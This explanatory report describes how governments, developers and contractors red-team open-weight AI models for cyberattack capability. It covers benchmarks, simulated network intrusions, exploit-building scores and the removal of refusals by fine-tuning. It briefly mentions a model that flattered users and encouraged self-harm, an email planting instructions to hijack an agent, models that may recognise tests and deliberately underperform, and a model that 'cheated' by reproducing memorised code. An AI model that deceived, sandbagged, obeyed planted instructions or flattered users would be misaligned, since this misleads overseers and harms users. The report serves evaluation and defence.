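# Evaluating the cybersecurity risks of open-weight AI models through red teaming

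## What open-weight models are and how their cyber risk is tested

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The most capable ones in 2026 are large language models from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI's Kimi series, Z.ai's GLM series and the DeepSeek models. People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat website. Both kinds can write and run programs, which is useful for breaking into computers as well as for building software. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its attacker or misuser would. Evaluators use it to estimate how much a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

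These tests have become more urgent as open-weight models have improved. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that Moonshot's newest model attacked three simulated computer networks about as well as a closed model that Anthropic released in June.

### What publishing the weights changes

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned during training, and in effect they are the model (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Publishing the weights is not enough to make a model open source in the strict sense, because the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the training data and the code, which most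 developers of open-weight models keep private (De Gregorio, 2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*). The distinction makes little difference to cyber risk, since the developer loses control of the model either way.

Developers of closed models rely on two layers of protection. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account bans that a developer runs around a model. Model-level safeguards are behaviours trained into the weights, chiefly refusing harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither layer reliably protects a model once its weights are published. Filters are separate from the weights, so someone running the model privately can leave them out, even if the developer published them with the model. Refusals are trained into the weights, but further training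 can remove them, and people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to do this. Casper and colleagues hold that enough retraining will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the retraining require a lot of resources. Evaluators therefore have to allow for malicious fine-tuning, which is further training of a released model to remove its refusals or raise its harmful capability.

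An open-weight release is also permanent. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month, because existing copies would keep working. The provider of a closed model can also monitor traffic, check who its customers are and close accounts, but nobody can do this for a downloaded model. De Gregorio adds that tracing an attack to a particular model becomes harder. No single company has records from which researchers could count how often attackers use a downloaded model.

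Access to a model can range from internal use to paid interfaces to free downloads, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats the public release of the weights as the decisive change. Until then, the developer can still update a filter, cut off a user or shut the model down.

Many users want this independence from the developer. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the main reasons. An organisation can host the model privately without sending data to a provider, adapt it to its own tasks, pay only for the computing, and count on the model not to change or disappear. Some safety research also needs the weights. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek R1, which let outsiders study a model close to the leading closed ones. Open weights also help with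 testing, for which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends fixed versions of a model so that different groups can repeat the same procedure. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study from Z.ai's commercial rival Anthropic that criticises the model's release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) accept that its hacking skill can also help people secure their systems.

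### Capability, compliance and harm

Arguments about these models often fail to separate what a model can do, what it will do when asked, and how much real-world harm results. A single model can rate very differently on each. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provides a good example.

In a capability test, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones for building exploits, which are code or inputs that turn a software flaw into an effect the attacker wants. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, reached 57.2%. CAISI tested compliance by giving GLM-5.2 a set of 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them. But it never refused when the testers gave it ten exploit-building tasks to work through with tools, without an overtly malicious framing.

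Neither result is enough to determine how much harm would follow, because that depends on who uses the model, how well their targets defend themselves, and what attackers could already do without it. Evaluators use the word uplift for how much more a person can do with a model than without it. They also distinguish absolute risk, the total risk from a model's capabilities, from marginal risk, the part that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. Trials that compare people with and without a model measure uplift most directly, though Zhang notes that the results vary with the participants, tasks and time allowed.

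Refusals can distort capability scores, because a model that refuses a test task scores nothing on it, and the low score can be mistaken for a lack of skill. CAISI therefore measured the capability of closed models on versions with the system-level safeguards switched off, and measured compliance on the versions open to the public. A refusal rate is less informative for an open-weight model. CAISI treats its refusal results as a lower bound on misuse, because they show only what prompting can achieve, and a person who hosts the model can also remove the refusals.

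### Misusers and outside attackers

The adversary in a test may be the person running the model, who wants help attacking someone else, or an outsider attacking a system built on the model. Outsiders have become a serious concern because of AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a command line. An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write. In agent hijacking, an attacker adds text to this material to make the agent serve the attacker instead of its user. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the company's first open-weight model, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions telling the agent to forward a security code to an outside address.

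Open weights affect misuse and hijacking differently. Someone who wants to misuse a model can remove its safeguards. In a hijacking, the victim is the model's operator, who has good reason to keep the safeguards and add more. However, an outsider could use the published weights to rehearse an attack on an identical copy. A model can also resist hijacking without refusing misuse. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, but the model never declined to build an exploit.

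### The attacks that evaluators test

Published tests cover eight main kinds of activity:

- Finding flaws means searching a program or a running system for mistakes that an attacker could use.
- Building exploits means turning a flaw into a working attack, at worst one that achieves arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target.
- Reverse engineering means working out what a finished program does without seeing its source code.
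- Web attacks go after websites and the services behind them.
- In cryptography tasks, the model tries to break weak or badly used encryption.
- Multi-step network intrusion means moving through an organisation's network from a first foothold to a final target.
- Malicious requests, which have an openly harmful purpose, show whether the model refuses.
- Agent hijacking, the outsider's attack, shows whether planted text can turn an agent against its user.

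Evaluators usually test individual technical skills with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security puzzles in which the model must break into a prepared target and retrieve a hidden string. To test network intrusion, they use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry an attack through many linked steps. One range that recurs in the British tests has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. It has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Tests with malicious requests often add jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with something it would otherwise refuse.

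### From threat model to report

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the fullest official account of the testing procedure. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The guidance leaves safeguard testing and agents' long tasks to other documents, though many of its practices also apply to agents, and it does not cover how to interpret results. A draft from NIST, the US standards agency, does cover interpretation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the draft's three stages as choosing objectives and tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Reflection AI's evaluation of Beam is an example of what these stages involve.

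An evaluation starts from a threat model, which states who might attack, with what means and for what purpose. Reflection AI named two outcomes it wanted to rule out: a severe attack on critical infrastructure, and a broader shift in advantage from defenders to attackers. It did not describe the attacker in any detail, which is common. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found that five describe no cyber attacker. Amazon's policy mentions someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, while the start-up Magic's describes a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing. For an attack by an outsider, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends specifying which channels the attacker can write to (the user's messages, the output of tools, the agent's memory) and whether the goal is to steal data, redirect the agent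 or disable it.

Evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The appropriate k depends on the attacker they have in mind. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred would better match an attacker's time and money, which evaluators can't answer without describing the attacker.

Next, the evaluators decide what to measure and which tests to use. They can choose automated tests, probing by human experts, or uplift trials with human participants; NIST cautions that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. Reflection AI chose to measure hacking without human help, using 50 CTF challenges from Irregular, a contractor that specialises in security evaluations. Irregular does not publish the challenges, so Beam could not have memorised the solutions. Under the test protocol, Beam worked in an isolated machine, usually stocked with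 standard security tools. It could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge and earned credit only for submitting the exact hidden string.

The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to tune their prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results from another set they have not looked at, to reduce the risk of fitting the settings to the test. Reflection AI ran Beam in its own general-purpose scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. The company had not tuned this scaffold for security work, and it acknowledges that a stronger one could raise the score materially. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, while most of the models in the comparison solved all or nearly all of them, yet it had the second-highest count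 on the hard ones. This pattern would be odd if only skill limited the model, so the scaffold may have lowered its score.

Evaluators keep full logs of the tests and read them for cases where the model found an answer online, misread an instruction, quietly refused, or remarked that it was being tested. Evaluators who host an open-weight model themselves also risk configuring it wrongly, which can weaken the model without showing up in the average score. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, and it guarded against this problem by reproducing two of the scores that Z.ai had published.

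Reporting the results involves judgement. Reflection AI based its "Limited" rating of Beam's cyber risk on comparison with similar open-weight models and on considerations outside the tests, such as the value of open release to defenders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that developers turn every attack they discover into a test that each new version must pass. For an open-weight model, this protects only later releases, because copies already in circulation keep the weakness.

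It matters who tests a model, because testers differ in their expertise, access and incentives. Developers know their model best and can test it before anyone else has it, but they are judging their own product. Contractors such as Irregular bring private tests and outside expertise, but the developer pays them. Competitors can also test open-weight models, because they don't need permission to use published weights. Fasano and colleagues tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and found that it lacks meaningful safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in that finding about a free rival. CAISI had published its own assessment of the same model twelve days earlier, so readers can check the Anthropic study against it.

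Government institutes have no model to sell, and they can test closed models with the safeguards off, so they can compare open-weight and closed models on equal terms. They usually test an open-weight model after its weights are published, but Kimi K3 was an exception. Moonshot opened the model to users on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, while Moonshot could still have changed that plan.

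## Laboratory tests of attack skill

Laboratory tests of attack skill range from single puzzles to break-ins across a whole simulated company. The narrow tests contain dozens or hundreds of tasks, so they measure individual skills fairly precisely. The broad tests are closer to what an intruder does, but evaluators have built far fewer of them. In the summer of 2026, the leading open-weight models came closest to closed models on the narrow tests, and newer open-weight models have since reduced the gap on broader work too.

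In all of these tests, the model works without human help. It issues commands through a scaffold, reads the output and decides what to try next. Evaluators limit the number of turns or tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) in each attempt. A model that reaches the limit fails the task even if it was making progress, so scores depend partly on the limit.

### Short tasks

UK AISI compares open-weight and closed models on 70 short tasks, each of which tests a particular skill such as reverse engineering, web attacks, cryptography, or finding and exploiting flaws. The institute sorts them by the experience a person would need:

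- 18 tasks suit a technical person with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst.
- 25 are for an apprentice with one to three years in the field.
- 19 are for a practitioner with three to ten years.
- 8 are for an expert with more than ten years.

The model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the institute reports the average success rate. The full suite has 96 tasks, but the institute uses 70 for this comparison because it also has results on those for older models.

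GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. It matched them at all four difficulty levels. Results at each level matter because 43 of the 70 tasks are in the two easier levels, so a model could get a good average while failing most of the hard tasks. The evidence is weakest at the expert level, which has only eight tasks, so one extra success can noticeably change the result. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

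UK AISI checked whether a small token budget could have made the models look evenly matched by stopping the stronger ones early. It ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. The institute made no special effort at elicitation, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate what the open-weight models can do. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts overcame the refusals.

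GLM-5.2 matched the February models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, but it was still well short of the best closed models at the time of this comparison. In April 2026, UK AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in cyber capability with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

CAISI's results on CTF-Archive show roughly how far open-weight models still trail closed ones. CTF-Archive is a public set of 285 difficult CTF challenges from a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed 112 challenges (39.3%). Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 48.4%, Mythos Preview 65.6% and GPT-5.5 70.5%. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, on only some of the challenges and estimated that it would complete about 32% of the full set.

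Each measured score has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the test can't show whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview is better at these puzzles. GLM-5.2 scored lower than both by far more than chance would explain.

CyberGym, another public benchmark, uses flaws from real software. The model normally starts with a description of a flaw and the program's source code, and it succeeds if it produces an input that triggers the flaw. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes CyberGym as a test of how well models can find known vulnerabilities, but noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a review of the benchmarks on which Z.ai reported results, fairly objects that it measures something else.

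Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 84.5% on CyberGym. Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The difference is too small to establish that GLM-5.3 is better at hacking. Both models scored above 80%, so the benchmark also has little room left to distinguish them.

GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but trailed both on a harder test of exploit building. Axios took both results from Z.ai's own announcement. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Such practice can build real skill, but it may help most on tests that resemble the practice.

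Triggering a known flaw is also very different from discovering a new one. As noze notes, the paper that introduced CyberGym reports 759 raw crashes, from which manual checking confirmed nine zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers), or about one for every 84 crashes.

### Building exploits

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get from crashing a program to controlling it, which is usually an attacker's goal. It uses 41 flaws dating from after 2023 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The model doesn't have to find the flaw, because the patch indicates where it is.

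Real attackers have a similar opportunity. When a software company publishes a fix, anyone can study it to learn what the flaw was, and users who have not installed the update remain exposed. A model that could quickly turn fixes into exploits would give those users less time to update.

ExploitBench has 16 ordered milestones for each flaw. The first ones require the model to make V8 run the faulty code and then crash. Later ones require it to read and change parts of the computer's memory that should be out of its reach, and then to control which instruction the program carries out next. The last is arbitrary code execution, which earns all 16 points. A grading tool runs the code the model submits and checks what it does, so even a convincing description of an attack earns no points.

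The overall score is the share of all available milestones that the model reaches:

score = milestones reached ÷ (41 flaws × 16 milestones)

The maximum score is 656 milestones. Because the test gives partial credit, a model can score fairly well without completing an attack. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it scored 32%, or about five milestones per flaw, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable US models achieved it on an average of 20.

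This difference matters more than the overall score for someone without much skill, because an exploit that stops halfway up the ladder does not give them control of anything. A skilled attacker might be able to finish it by hand, but ExploitBench does not measure how much time the partial work would save. The 41 failures also do not prove that a model can never succeed. If Kimi K3 had a 5% chance of success on each flaw, it would still fail on all 41 about one time in eight.

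GLM-5.3 reached the top of the ladder a few weeks later. Z.ai announced the model on August 14, 2026, but withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. The company reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's, and two government bodies then checked the claim.

CAISI was the first, publishing its assessment on September 17. GLM-5.3 scored an average of about 9.8 points out of 16, or roughly 61%, counting the best of three tries at each flaw. That figure appears in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks to date, though still behind the leading American systems.

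The second was Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency. On October 2, it reported that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this finding on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced. The institute then tested GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark and published the results on October 30. It gave the model one try at each flaw, with a limit of 300 turns.

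GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. These are the scores after the institute corrected settings that had kept GLM-5.3 from submitting most of its work. The institute also groups the milestones into five tiers. GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on eight flaws, achieving arbitrary code execution on seven and control over the next instruction on the eighth. Opus 4.8 reached that tier on one flaw and GLM-5.2 on none. GLM-5.3 reached at least the middle tier on 31 of the 41 flaws, compared with 19 for Opus 4.8 and 5 for GLM-5.2.

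GLM-5.3 averaged 52%, but it took control through only 17% of the flaws, with one try at each. These seven complete exploits earned 112 of its roughly 342 points. It earned the other two-thirds on flaws where it fell short of code execution.

The table lists the published ExploitBench scores from lowest to highest. The testers used different settings and numbers of tries, so small differences between rows are not meaningful.

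| Model | Weights | Score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.0% | Japan's AI Safety Institute, in 日本時事新聞 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 32.6% | Japan's AI Safety Institute, in 日本時事新聞 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
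| GLM-5.3 | Open | 52.1% | Japan's AI Safety Institute, in 日本時事新聞 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai, in ChinaTechNews |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | about 61% | CAISI (best of three tries), in 日本時事新聞 |

Three separate organisations found an improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, and it is much larger than the differences between testers' results. The table is weaker evidence on whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview, because the highest GLM-5.3 score comes from taking the best of three tries.

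CAISI's July results also suggest that exploit building and puzzle solving are partly separate skills. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, which tests exploit building, but not on the CTF-Archive puzzles. GLM-5.2 scored 60% as high as Mythos Preview on the puzzles but only 37% as high on exploit building. Compared with GPT-5.5, it scored a little over half as high on both tests. How far behind an open-weight model appears therefore depends on both the task and the closed model used for comparison.

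In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The ExploitBench scores are higher because they include credit for partial progress. In the Japanese test, the closest equivalent is the 17% of flaws on which GLM-5.3 achieved code execution. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview about five months earlier as the first model able to do this for sophisticated exploits.

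A complete exploit on ExploitBench does not show that a model can break into someone's browser, because the benchmark runs V8 without Chrome's other protections, such as the sandbox that keeps web code away from the rest of the computer. Japan's AI Safety Institute cautions that taking control of V8 alone does not get an attacker past these protections or give them access to the whole computer. The grading tool checks only what an exploit achieved, so someone has to examine the code and logs to learn whether the model used the intended flaw.

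A low score needs similar caution. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute warns that failure under one set of conditions does not show that an open-weight model lacks the ability. People who download the model can change its tools, the information it receives and how they run it.

### Attacks on simulated networks

An intruder in a company's network has to combine many skills and keep track of a plan for hours. Cyber ranges test whether a model can do this. The best documented is "The Last Ones", the British range with 32 steps. Its machines are divided among four subnets, or separate sections of a network, and the model starts with access to one part of the network. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many as one attempt at a short task. The usual score is the average number of steps a model completes over ten runs.

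GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. It had done better on the short tasks, where it matched the newer Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading closed models for cyber tasks even when it came out. UK AISI found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges. It puts less weight on this comparison than on the one from the short tasks because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

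Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. One of Kimi K3's ten runs finished, so the other nine stopped at around step 15 on average. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

Until recently, few models had completed such an attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of UK AISI's multi-step simulations. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones", and the two most reliable did so in six and seven out of ten runs.

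Kimi K3 was therefore much less reliable than the best closed models, but ten runs are too few to measure the gap precisely. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

Even a low success rate could be useful to an attacker who can try again. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

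pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run has a 10% chance of success, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success, and twenty runs give 88%. This calculation fits a simulated network, which evaluators reset after each run, better than a real company, where a failed attempt may alert defenders who can then block the attacker's access.

"The Last Ones" leaves out this risk because it has no defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. It also has no defensive software, and its designers built in a path from the starting point to the goal, which a real network may not have. These differences make the range easier to attack than a well-defended company. But the range also excludes human help. A person could get the model past an obstacle or tell it to abandon a dead end, so the model's average of 17 steps on its own is not an upper limit on what the two could do together.

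Models often stop making progress long before they run out of tokens or reach the goal, and the reason can't be determined from the step count. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI says the model may lack the technical skill for the next step, or may have the skill but be unable to sustain a plan over such a long task.

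These explanations have different implications for risk, because a person could break the attack into shorter jobs for a model that loses track of its plan, while a missing technical skill would be harder to work around. To distinguish them, evaluators could give the model the difficult step as a separate task. They could also start a run just after that step to see whether the model can handle the later ones, since a model that stalls at step 11 in a normal run never reaches step 20.

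Kimi K3.1 Pro has since roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks, so the large gap in July between Kimi K3 and the best US models is no longer a good measure of the strongest open-weight model's skill.

Irregular, the contractor whose CTF challenges Reflection AI used for Beam, tests the same kind of long attack with scenarios based on real incidents. The model must choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when something fails. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none of them. Irregular tested Z.ai's official release of the model, and the result was the strongest Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

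In the successful runs, GLM-5.3 used its access to one application to reach services inside the network, set up other connections when it needed them, and coordinated work across several machines. It also operated remote desktops automatically and wrote and repaired its own programs for extracting data. These runs are better evidence of sustained planning than a short task, because the model had to maintain and adjust its approach across several stages. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

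OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. AsiaOne notes that the two sets of scenarios were not identical, so this score can be compared only roughly with three of 13. Because a scenario counts as complete after one success, a model that succeeds once in many attempts gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time. The cheating in the headline of Pogorelec's article refers to separate tests in which GLM-5.3 reproduced memorised code, not to these three attacks.

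### What an attempt costs

Price affects how many attempts an attacker can afford. UK AISI used each developer's advertised prices to estimate that a run on "The Last Ones" using the full 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

For the price of one Opus run, someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times. The extra runs would help only if the model had some chance of success. If it lacked a skill the attack requires, it would probably get stuck at the same point each time.

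The institute also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An open-weight model that is good enough for the job can therefore be much cheaper.

The Japanese test gives similar figures for exploit building. GLM-5.3 needed an average of 11.3 million tokens to reach the lowest tier of the ladder, more than either of the other two models, but this cost $3.70, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8, because GLM-5.3 has a lower price per token. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws cost an estimated $679 and took about 74 hours of computing time, or a little under two hours per flaw. Seven attempts ended in arbitrary code execution, so each complete exploit cost about $97, including failures. The $97 figure applies only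 to exploits for known flaws in V8, with the patch supplied.

All these figures are estimates based on list prices. UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, whose charges may differ. Someone who runs a model privately pays for hardware and electricity instead, and the cost per attempt depends on how fully they use the hardware.

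## Why a score can be too high or too low

Japan's AI Safety Institute ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench twice. The model averaged 0.61 points out of 16 in the first run and 8.34 in the second. Between the runs, the institute changed three settings in the scaffold but did not alter the model.

日本時事新聞 reports that the institute found the fault in GLM-5.3's logs. GLM-5.2 had averaged 2.80 points under the original settings, so GLM-5.3 seemed much worse at building exploits than its predecessor. But GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 flaws, so it would have earned nothing on those even if it had built a working exploit. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of its exchanges with the scaffold.

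GLM-5.3 writes out its reasoning before it acts, and it can lose track of what it was doing if the scaffold discards that text. The institute set the scaffold to keep the reasoning it received, send earlier reasoning back to the model, and state explicitly that reasoning mode was on. Calls to the grading tool rose from 19 to 181, and every flaw was graded. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it can't tell how much each one mattered.

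The same correction raised GLM-5.2's score much less, from 2.80 to 3.37 points. The original settings had lowered GLM-5.3's score by more than 90% and GLM-5.2's by about a sixth, which reversed their ranking. The institute noticed because the first result was so implausible. If the settings had lowered GLM-5.3's score only to six points, it would have looked like ordinary progress, and probably nobody would have questioned it.

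### Hosting and compression

CAISI took two precautions against this kind of error when it hosted GLM-5.2. It used the settings Z.ai recommends, including one that preserves the model's reasoning. It then ran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores: GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. CAISI reproduced the published results on both, which is good evidence that its copy of the model was intact and that it had made no major mistake in running it.

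The check is weaker for long cyber tasks. Both tests consist of self-contained questions, so they would probably not expose a fault that appears only when the model works with tools over hundreds of turns, as in the Japanese case. CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score also has a standard error of two percentage points, so a small loss could go unnoticed. Reproducing a published score on a long task would be a better check. The Japanese institute came close to doing so on ExploitBench, where its corrected score was 52.1% and Z.ai had reported 54.4%.

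CAISI also wanted to know whether compression had weakened the model. Developers often compress a model by storing each parameter with less precision. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each and half that at 8 bits. CAISI ran the 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve it to customers.

An attacker with less hardware than the data-centre chips CAISI used might have to compress the model further, which could make it weaker than the version CAISI tested. A laboratory score can therefore be too high for some attackers even when the evaluators made no mistakes.

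### Scaffolds and budgets

Even a scaffold that works as intended, without a mistake like the Japanese fault, can limit a model's score. Z.ai published a CyberGym score of 68.7% for GLM-5.1, using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code as the scaffold. Tencent (2026) ran the same model in its own security system, where it scored 84.0%. In that system, a managing agent divides the work among other agents that have specialised tools and written procedures. With this help, GLM-5.1 nearly matched the 84.5% that Z.ai later reported for the newer GLM-5.3.

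NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, got even higher scores with a system built around its own red team's methods. It reports 93.63% with GLM-5.2 and 95.02% with GLM-5.3. The newer model scored only 1.4 percentage points higher, but there was little room for a larger gain because both scores are close to the maximum.

These scores are probably a better guide to what a skilled team could achieve than to what a beginner could do with standard tools. They also suggest that UK AISI may have underestimated open-weight models by more than the slight amount it assumed. Tencent's and Z.ai's results differ by 15 points, but they come from CyberGym, a different test, so that figure does not carry over to UK AISI's tasks.

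Even the wording of a prompt can change a score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt recommended by Z.ai, which only specified how the model should lay out its answer.

Budgets are harder to compare than they look. A model working through many turns rereads much of the earlier conversation each time, so most of the tokens it processes may be repeats. CAISI allows for this on CTF-Archive by giving each kind of token a different weight:

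weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

The limit is one million weighted tokens. Suppose a model writes 500,000 tokens and reads 19.25 million, of which 500,000 are new and the rest are reread. It has then used exactly one million weighted tokens, although it has processed nearly 20 million. Someone comparing this limit with UK AISI's 2.5 million tokens per short task could easily misjudge which is more generous.

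A low token limit is a particular problem for models that use many tokens. GLM-5.3 needed 11.3 million tokens on average to reach the lowest tier of ExploitBench, so a limit of a few million would probably have ended many of its attempts before they earned a point. An attacker who can pay for more tokens doesn't face that limit.

### Refusals and recognising a test

Refusals may have lowered CAISI's capability scores, because CAISI left every model's trained-in refusals in place. If an open-weight model refused a task, its score would understate what an attacker could do with it after removing the refusals. Refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, since the model never refused on the ten tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

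A model could also score below its real ability without refusing, if it recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Many cyber tests are easy to recognise because they have a prepared target, a hidden string to retrieve and no other users on the network.

In safeguard tests, a model might refuse more often if it identifies the prompt as a test of its behaviour, or comply more often if it classifies the target as fake. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, UK AISI's July comparison and their joint assessment of Kimi K3 do not report testing for either effect, so how much their scores were affected, if at all, is unknown.

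Evaluators could check whether a model behaves differently when a task looks like a test by giving it the same task in two forms, one resembling a test and the other ordinary work. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but only if their logs contain that reasoning. The logs from the first Japanese run contained hardly any.

### Answers from memory

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. ExploitBench uses known flaws, and Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that GLM-5.3's training data may have included published analyses, fixes or attack code for them. The grading tool can confirm that an exploit works, but it can't show whether the model devised or remembered it.

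In CAISI's tests of programming skill, GLM-5.2 came much closer to GPT-5.5 on a public benchmark than on a private one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test based on real software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, which CAISI created and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Memorised answers could explain part of the difference, but so could the tasks, since SWE-Bench Verified involves repairing programs and PortBench involves translating them into another programming language. Both cyber benchmarks in CAISI's table of results are public, so memorised answers could have raised those scores too.

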